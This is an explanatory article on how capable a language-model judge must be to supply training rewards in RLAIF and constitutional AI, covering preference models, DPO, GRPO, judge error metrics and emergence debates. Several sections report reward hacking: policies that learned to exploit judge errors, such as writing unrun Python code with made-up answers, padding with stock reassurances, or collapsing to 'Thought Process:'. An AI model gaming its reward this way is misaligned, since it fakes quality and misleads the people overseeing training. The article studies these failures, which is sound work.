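# How capable a language model must be to serve as the judge in RLAIF and constitutional AI

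## How an AI judge supplies the training signal

Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a language model to continue a passage, but not necessarily to answer well. Developers therefore train the model further on judgments about which of its answers are better. People make those judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while another language model makes them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Constitutional AI is an early and influential form of RLAIF in which the developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and prompt a model to apply them.

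The AI judge grades answers from the model being trained, which is called the policy. Training makes the policy produce more of the kinds of answers the judge grades highly, including those it grades highly by mistake. A developer who wants to use a small or cheap judge therefore needs to know how capable it must be, which depends partly on the stage of training where it is used.

### From human labels to AI labels

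RLHF usually has three steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes them in statistical terms. In the first step, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers. In the second, they show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a preference model to the choices (most papers call it a reward model). The preference model takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a score, r. The standard way to relate scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88.

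In the third step, the policy writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The preference model is imperfect, so without the penalty the policy might drift far enough to produce bad answers that score well.

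RLAIF keeps the same pipeline but has an AI model label the pairs instead of people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared training on human labels with training on labels from Google's PaLM 2 models, and estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. In statistical terms, Liu and colleagues describe the AI's preference probability as a proxy for the human one. The proxy's value depends on how closely it matches human judgment and how its errors affect the models trained on it.

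### The two stages of constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained solely for helpfulness, using human feedback, which often complied with harmful requests.

The first stage is supervised. The model answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful response. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a pre-written instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, the model writes that the intrusion would violate the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrites the answer under a second instruction and advises against the intrusion. Each pair of critique and revision instructions forms one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, drew one at random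 for each revision, and collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. They left out the critiques, so the model learned to give the revised kind of answer straight away. This shortens the reinforcement learning that follows, because the model already produces many acceptable answers and has less to discover by trial.

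In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate model, the judge, compares them. The judge is usually a model that has only been pretrained. Its prompt presents the conversation, states one principle, lists the two answers as options (A) and (B), and ends where the letter of the chosen option should come. Bai and colleagues again wrote 16 principles and sampled one for each comparison. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, described as the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The prompt begins with a few solved examples in the same layout, so that a model trained only to continue text has a pattern to follow.

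This produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The best-known demonstration of RLAIF therefore used its AI judge only for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The preference model, not the judge, supplied every score during reinforcement learning, which drew on about 1.28 million prompts.

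### One comparison in numbers

Suppose, for example, that the judge gives the letter A a log-probability of −1.20 and the letter B one of −2.05. These correspond to probabilities of 0.30 and 0.13, with the rest spread over other possible continuations. Dividing each probability by their sum of 0.43 gives 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

That pair of numbers is the label the preference model is trained to match. If the preference model scores both answers equally, it implies a probability of 0.50 that A is better. The training loss, −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), is lowest when p equals 0.7, so training widens the gap between the two scores until r_A − r_B is about 0.85. With a hard label, 1 for A and 0 for B, training would keep widening the gap without limit. The soft label records how strongly the judge prefers an answer as well as which one it prefers, but this helps only if the strength of the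 preference is informative.

Lee and colleagues used almost the same method, with the tokens "1" and "2" in place of the letters. They queried the judge twice for each pair, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the two scores, because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. An answer that gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second is labelled 0.6.

### Three places to put the judge

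**Labeling pairs for a preference model.** In the arrangement just described, the judge labels all the pairs before reinforcement learning starts, so even a large, slow judge may be practical. But the preference model learns from answers by an early version of the policy, and as the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones in the training data, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

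**Choosing between fresh pairs.** Here there is no preference model at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight from pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near that reference. In plain terms, training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one, measured against where each stood in the reference model. The formula follows from the RLHF objective: at the optimum of that objective, an answer's reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

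Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new answers at every step and the judge picks the better one. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a small PaLM 2 policy and a large PaLM 2 judge. Human raters preferred the online policy's summary in 64% of comparisons and the offline policy's in 8%, and the rest were ties. The online policy did better with AI labels than the offline policy did with human labels, but the runs differed in both the source of the labels and whether the answers were newly generated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

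In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) use the same loop to train policies to write stories. Each batch has 192 prompts with two stories per prompt. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. A judge that simply favours whichever story comes first therefore reduces the amount of training data but does not add wrong labels.

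The judge can also score one answer at a time, with the score used directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues prompt the judge for a score from 1 to 10, average the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. With the same small judge, human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained through a preference model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after a correction for length. The researchers attribute this modest advantage to querying the judge directly and avoiding a stale preference model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also favours scalar rewards, describing the restriction to binary preferences as a bottleneck for online AI feedback.

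Many current systems that use rewards of this kind rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

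When rewards are normalized within each group of answers, the effect of a lenient judge depends on whether it is equally lenient with all of them. Suppose a judge accepts (1) or rejects (0) each of four answers. If it accepts all four, every advantage is zero, so the prompt provides no training signal and the computation is wasted. If it accepts only one, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each. If all four answers are bad, wrongly accepting one therefore reinforces that answer more strongly than it discourages any of the others.

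### Measuring a judge

To measure how good a judge is, researchers need a trusted standard, here called the reference evaluator, which can be an answer key, human raters, or a larger model. The table below shows a judge's scores, from 1 to 10, for ten invented answers. Each of the five prompts has one good answer and one bad answer, according to the reference evaluator. The judge accepts any answer that scores 6 or more.

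| Prompt | Score of the good answer | Score of the bad answer | Higher score goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (accepted) | 4 (rejected) | good answer |
| 2 | 9 (accepted) | 1 (rejected) | good answer |
| 3 | 7 (accepted) | 8 (accepted) | bad answer |
| 4 | 6 (accepted) | 2 (rejected) | good answer |
| 5 | 3 (rejected) | 5 (rejected) | bad answer |

*Agreement* is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the same answer as the reference. Here agreement is three out of five, or 60%, while random guessing would average 50%.

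The *true positive rate* is the share of good answers the judge accepts, here four out of five, or 0.8. The *false positive rate* is the share of bad answers it accepts, here one out of five, or 0.2. The difference between them, 0.6, is Youden's index, J. When J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information. All three figures depend on the cut-off. If the judge accepted every answer scored 3 or higher, the true positive rate would rise to 1.0 and the false positive rate to 0.6, and J would fall to 0.4.

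*AUC* (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one, and it doesn't require a cut-off. The good answer scores higher in 20 of the table's 25 pairings, so the AUC is 0.80. This is higher than the 60% agreement because AUC also counts pairings across different prompts, such as the good answer to prompt 1 against the bad answer to prompt 5. DPO and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so a pooled AUC can overstate how well a judge would work for them.

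All of these numbers describe a judge on a particular set of answers, and training changes that set. In *reward hacking*, the policy gains reward through the judge's errors while real quality stalls or falls. In the table, the average score is 5.5 and half of the answers are good. If the policy learned to write every answer like the bad answer to prompt 3, the average score would rise to 8 and none of the answers would be good. Liu and colleagues express true quality as the learned reward plus an error, and show that even if a reward is accurate on average, optimisation will favour the answers that the reward overrates.

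In practice, policies do learn to produce flawed answers that the judge rewards. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained policies added stock reassurances to their answers, telling users that they were valued and cared for, whatever the prompt. Such failures are easier to check in mathematics. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter policy whose fluent solution ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the study accepted it. Late in training, that judge's false positive rate was about 0.5, and the other judges' rates were between 0.76 and 0.99.

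### Why size has stood in for capability

Much of the literature describes judges by their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, because this number is known before any testing and larger models in a series built the same way generally judge better. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy on 438 comparisons against model size and took the trend to suggest that models above 52 billion parameters would compete with preference models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues found that agreement with human preferences on summaries rose from 62.7% to 73.8% to 78.0% across three increasing sizes of PaLM 2.

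But in the same experiments, the prompt also affected the result. A prompt with detailed instructions and eight solved examples lowered the largest PaLM 2 model's figure to 69.8%, below that of the middle-sized model. Training matters even more. Raychev and colleagues tested a judge with 4 billion parameters on pairs of stories that a 32-billion-parameter reference evaluator had labeled. Before further training, the judge agreed with the labels 60.0% of the time. It reached 64.7% after fine-tuning on written reasoning from Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model from which the researchers had built the evaluator, and 83.2% after training with GRPO on the correct verdicts. They also caution that, even within the single model family they used, size is not cleanly separated from other differences between the models.

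## What "capable enough" can mean, and whether there is a sharp threshold

Size alone doesn't determine how well a model judges, so it is more useful to define "capable enough" by what the judge's feedback achieves. There are at least four such definitions, and a judge can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards for a judge

A judge passes the *informative* threshold if its verdicts beat chance, meaning that it picks the better answer in more than half of all pairs, or accepts good answers more often than bad ones (J above zero). It passes the *useful* threshold if training on its verdicts improves the policy. It passes the *parity* threshold if its labels are as good as human labels, which can mean that it agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, or that its labels produce an equally good policy. It passes the *durable* threshold if the policy keeps improving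 through long training on its verdicts, without reward hacking.

A judge can do far better than guessing on a balanced test and still make a policy worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that supply rewards. In one of these, Yan and colleagues found that judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

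A judge can also be useful without reaching parity. In programming, tests can replace human labels. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the verdicts of such tests while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. When the verdicts rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no incorrect ones, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 12.8% to 16.0%. With uncorrupted verdicts, it reached 20.8%.

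Near-perfect agreement at the start of training doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay reliable either. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built an arithmetic checker that judged every answer correctly, except that it accepted anything containing the word "python". It made very few errors on the policy's early answers, but by the end of training the policy's accuracy had fallen from 16% to 2%. Language-model judges can fail in a similar way. In the baseline run of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), reward rose while the policy's accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth both fell.

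The four thresholds are not strictly ordered, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working from checklists that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. They also describe *Spurious Rewards*, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward carries no information, so an improvement in the policy doesn't prove that the judge was informative. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly did not show these gains. Researchers disagree about the cause, and possible explanations include a quirk of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits and earlier exposure to the test problems. A claim that a weak judge is useful therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards.

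The published figures of 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters are not estimates of the same minimum, because papers that report thresholds don't always test the same thing.

### The informative threshold for pairs

Of the four, only the informative threshold has a simple derivation. Suppose a judge compares two answers, one of which really is better, and picks the better one with probability q. Suppose also that q is the same for every pair. Count a label for the better answer as +1 and a label for the worse answer as −1. The average label is then

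q × (+1) + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

If a judge picks the better answer with probability q, and correct labels count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, the average label is 2q − 1. That is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. At q = 0.6 the average is 0.2, a fifth of the signal from a perfect judge. Below q = 0.5 the average is negative, and training on the labels pushes the policy toward worse answers.

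More labels can make up for a weak signal. Random variation in the average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n. For the signal, 2q − 1, to exceed this variation by a given factor, (2q − 1)√n must reach a fixed value, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(2q − 1)².

| Probability of picking the better answer (q) | Remaining signal (2q − 1) | Labels needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
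| 0.55 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

With enough data, a preference model trained on these labels still ranks the answers correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it learns a score gap of log(q/(1 − q)) between the better and the worse answer, where q is the probability that the judge picks the better one. The gap is about 1.4 at q = 0.8 and 0.4 at q = 0.6, and it stays positive as long as q is above 0.5. On this account, the judge only has to beat chance, and the practical minimum depends on how many labels a developer can afford.

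If q equaled agreement with human preferences, the smallest PaLM 2 judge that Lee and colleagues tested, at 62.7%, would need about 15 times as many labels as a perfect judge, and the largest, at 78.0%, about three times as many. If AI labels were a tenth of the price of human labels, the largest judge would look like a good way to save money, but the smallest might not save any. These estimates are rough because people also make mistakes and disagree. A judge that departs from a human label isn't always wrong, and a fair comparison would also have to treat the human labels as imperfect.

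The more serious weakness is the assumption that q is the same for every pair. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and the data contain equal numbers of both. Its overall accuracy is 65%, which is above chance, but on the hard pairs the remaining signal is −0.2, so adding labels makes the preference model more confident in the wrong ranking.

### The informative threshold for accepted and rejected answers

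Rad and colleagues derive a similar threshold for a judge that accepts or rejects single answers during GRPO. Let p be the share of the policy's answers to one prompt that are bad. The average reward is the judge's true positive rate for good answers and its false positive rate for bad ones, and J is the first rate minus the second. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, s, so the average advantage of good answers is J/s higher than that of bad answers.

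How far this advantage moves the policy depends on the mix of answers. If nearly all the answers are good, or nearly all are bad, a group offers little contrast to learn from, and an update changes the log-odds of a bad answer by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). Converting a change in log-odds to a change in probability brings in the same factor again. The result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

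where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The standard deviation s equals √(a(1 − a)), where a is the share of answers the judge accepts, or the true positive rate minus J times p.

As long as the policy produces some good and some bad answers, every factor except J is positive. The sign of J therefore fixes the direction of training:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero.
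- If J is zero, there is no systematic movement in either direction.
- If J is below zero, the share of bad answers rises towards one.

The judge in the earlier table of ten answers has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. When half of the policy's answers are bad, this judge accepts half of all answers, s is 0.5, and J/s is 1.2. A perfect judge would have a J/s of 2, so the policy improves at 60% of the speed it would with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues describe this as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow the policy down, but it reaches the same place given enough time.

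The two derivations agree about where the threshold lies. If a judge is right with probability q and is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad answers, its J is 2q − 1, which is zero when q = 1/2. The derivations differ on how much training a weak judge requires. The equation describes the average movement of the policy, and the time this takes grows only as 1/J. Real training uses small groups of answers, which adds random movement. When J is close to zero, this randomness can outweigh the average trend, and the calculation for pairs, in which the training required grows as 1/J², becomes the safer guide.

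The equation assumes that each update is small and that each group of answers comes from the current policy. It also assumes that the policy already produces at least a few good answers, because training can't reinforce something that never appears, and that there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the share of bad answers settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If the judge is informative, that share is lower than the starting model's, but how much lower depends on J, and longer training doesn't make up for a weak judge. RLHF and RLAIF commonly use this penalty, so "rate, not fate" is too optimistic for many real systems even if the judge's errors are random.

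To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers and no penalty. They ran the tests on each program, then flipped verdicts at random at preset rates. The table shows the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | True positive rate | Problems solved |
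|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so it can't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that open. The near-total collapse at J = −0.1 may also be partly due to the set-up. They point out that a failing policy may write longer answers, which get zero reward if they exceed the length limit, and this would lower the effective J further.

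The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how well training works, even when the checker's errors are random. The strict checker, which accepted no bad programs, trained a better policy than the lenient one, which rejected no good programs. Rad and colleagues connect this result with their long-run convergence rates, but those rates favour the lenient checker. The equation for early training fits the result better. When 87% of the answers are bad, J/s is about 1.6 for the strict checker and 0.7 for the lenient one, because the strict checker accepts so few answers that each accepted one gets a large advantage. The lenient checker would train the policy faster only on problems that the policy already solves more than half the time.

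### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Flipping verdicts at random ensures that the policy can't change the judge's error rates. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as its format or a particular word. If the policy can produce that property, training can change the judge's error rates, and the main premise of both derivations fails.

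They tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker graded the answers, and the researchers added one kind of error at a time. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps.

| Checker | Qwen3: correct answers | OLMo3: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
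| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, even at a rate of 50%. Systematic rejection of correct answers also did little damage, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered it. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Its J was close to zero at the start, yet the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the policy learned to give roughly correct answers, and the false positive rate approached 1 within about 50 steps, which left the policy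 little to learn from.

The "python" result is harder to reconcile with the theory. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so its true positive rate was always 1 and its J could not fall below zero, yet the policy still collapsed. A likely reason is that the policy could change how it answered but couldn't make its answers correct at will. At the start, an honest attempt at the sum was rewarded about one time in five, while an answer containing "python" was rewarded every time. The policy learned to write Python code that nothing would run, followed by a made-up result.

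The word "Certainly" was just as easy to produce but did less harm, because the policy could say it and then do the sum properly. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed with the exact checker, of the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. They trained separate OLMo policies with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" had a negative conditional advantage (−0.13) and appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and the policy trained with it ended with 2% of its answers correct. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of the untrained model's answers. It faded during training, and the policy reached 89% correct. With "to the result", a common phrase with a positive conditional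 advantage, the policy levelled off at 68% correct.

Whether a judge holds up during training depends partly on the policy it trains. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task, and the checker that ruined the other two policies trained it almost as well as an exact checker did. It also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a false reward. When "python" earned one only half the time, the policies did not exploit it.

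The researchers planted these simple errors, and errors in real judges may be harder to find or exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that occur naturally. A widely used set of Python problems has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests or a larger set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and the share of false rewards did not grow during training. Before this training, the model already wrote the same wrong programs, which suggests that training did not teach it to look for gaps in the tests. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and a larger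 model or a longer run might behave differently.

A systematic error is therefore dangerous mainly when the policy can find it and repeat it across many prompts. Gupta and Joshi draw this conclusion from the studies they reviewed, and report that several apparent contradictions disappear once they separate random errors from exploitable ones. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge that tended to accept the openings of solutions, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

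The boundary at J = 0 isn't fully reliable for random errors either. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Most of the evidence also comes from the Qwen family of models, with 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy using a Qwen model.

Error rates can also change without the policy exploiting the judge, because the judge sees different answers as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The same judge wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. These measurements come from fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how fast the rates would change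 in training. They do mean that a J measured once, on early answers, is not a reliable measure of the judge's performance later in training.

### Whether judging ability appears suddenly

The thresholds so far are points on a scale, and a judge might approach them gradually as models get bigger. If the ability to judge instead appeared suddenly at some size, tests on smaller models would not predict it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made this idea prominent, defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

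*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the probability of getting one token (a word or a piece of one) right rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the chance of credit is roughly that probability raised to the power L. This chance stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range.

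Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear abruptly when they scored exact answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted how many digits would need correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.

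A pass mark also makes gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a score rises gradually with the logarithm of model size and the researcher records only whether it exceeds a fixed value. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 while the score keeps rising gradually.

Judges often face tasks of this kind. Suppose a judge must check an answer against ten criteria, and its errors on them are independent. The table shows the chance that it gets all ten right. The last column gives J for a judge that accepts an answer only if it thinks the answer meets all ten criteria, assuming that good answers meet all of them and bad answers fail exactly one.

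| Accuracy on each criterion | Average number judged correctly | Chance of judging all ten correctly | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

A small improvement, from 8 to 9.5 correct criteria out of ten on average, raises the chance of a fully correct verdict more than fivefold and J sevenfold, but there is no point at which the ability suddenly appears. These increases depend on the assumption that errors on different criteria are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues also rely on independence in their argument, and acknowledge that it isn't true of real tokens. If all of a judge's errors fell on the same few answers, an accuracy of 0.90 on each criterion would mean a 0.90 chance of getting all ten right.

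The example also shows that a steep rise can matter even if the scoring method causes it. When training rewards an answer only if it passes every check, a small difference between two judges becomes a large difference in the signal the policy learns from. If the reward is instead the share of criteria met, the two judges' signals are much closer.

The main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that some jumps remain when the score is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were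 exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and still found the turning point. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the stated probabilities), had already been improving before that point, though they argue that this doesn't always reflect better performance on the task. Even by their account, the models improved gradually after the threshold. This looks more like a bend in a curve than a sudden jump, but a forecast made from the flat part would still miss the improvement.

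Their results are also a reason not to define the threshold by parameter count. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so a small model with enough training could match a larger one with less. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

Other replies concern sudden changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that models that differ only in their random starting values can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without. The average over such models could rise smoothly even if each model changed abruptly. The most recent review, *Understanding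 AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, and leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how the model works.

None of this work tested models as judges for RLAIF. The exam questions are the closest match, because a judge that answers "A" or "B" is also making a multiple-choice selection, and agreement counts each one as either right or wrong. If the probability a judge gives to the better answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as models get larger, its verdict flips from wrong to right, while a soft label changes by only 0.10. The agreement figures for the three PaLM 2 models show no sign of a sudden start, but even the smallest model was already above chance. To find out whether judging ability has a bend like the one Du and colleagues describe, researchers would need to test a series of weaker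 models and record their probabilities as well as their verdicts.

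## Following the grading instructions

A single agreement figure combines several abilities that can fail separately. The judge must return a verdict that the training program can read, give the same verdict when the two answers swap places, and judge the answers by the criterion in its instructions, not by their length, tone or fluency. An unreadable verdict mostly wastes data. A verdict that depends on order adds errors, but the trainer can detect them by asking again with the answers swapped. A judge that reliably prefers polished answers does more damage, because its wrong labels are consistent and this check misses them.

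### Returning a readable verdict

Bai et al. and Lee et al. avoided the first problem by reading the probabilities of two fixed tokens. When the judge in Lee et al. wrote out its reasoning first, the program added that reasoning and "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, then read the probabilities of "1" and "2". Every pair therefore received a label. But this method can hide a failure, because dividing by the two tokens' combined probability produces a normal-looking label even when that probability is only 1%.

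A judge that writes its verdict as text needs a parser, a program that finds the verdict in the output. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, rejects an output if the verdict is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, or if the judge merely copied the template "A/B/Tie".

Small models now pass this kind of check nearly every time. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to label the solution correct or incorrect. The output limit was either 10 tokens, enough for only a verdict, or 8,192, enough to reason first. The table shows seven of the judges.

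| Judge | Readable verdicts (10 tokens) | Accuracy (10 tokens) | Accuracy (8,192 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.06% | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94.02% | 43.15% | 65.53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.98% | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.00% | 79.76% | 81.77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.00% | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.99% | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.98% | 89.55% | 87.17% |

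With 10 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B was wrong more often than right. Unreadable outputs explain only 6 percentage points of its error rate, so most of its errors were readable verdicts that were wrong. Accuracy can also overstate a judge's ability here, because most of the solutions were probably correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and one of the eight sets in the test, the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems. A judge that accepted every solution would be about 89% accurate on that set, with a J of zero.

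Larger models can fail for reasons that have little to do with judging. Three of the models in the study always reason before answering, so they used up a 10-token limit before reaching a verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a parser could not read about 24% of one judge's verdicts, compared with almost none of another's, and traces the failures to a bug in text generation. When the judges had to fill in fixed fields, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid.

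A parser can also misread a clear verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model appeared in a first run to answer every trivia question correctly, because the parser searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT" and so matched the "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT". In training, this bug would give right and wrong answers the same reward, so J would be zero however good the judge was.

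### Giving the same verdict in either order

Lee and colleagues' experiment on judge size shows how much the order of two summaries can affect a judge's choice. They asked three sizes of PaLM 2 to compare summaries of Reddit posts, then swapped the two summaries and asked again. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different summary each time.

| Judge, largest to smallest | Agreement with human preferences | Same position picked both times | Position favoured in those cases |
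|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

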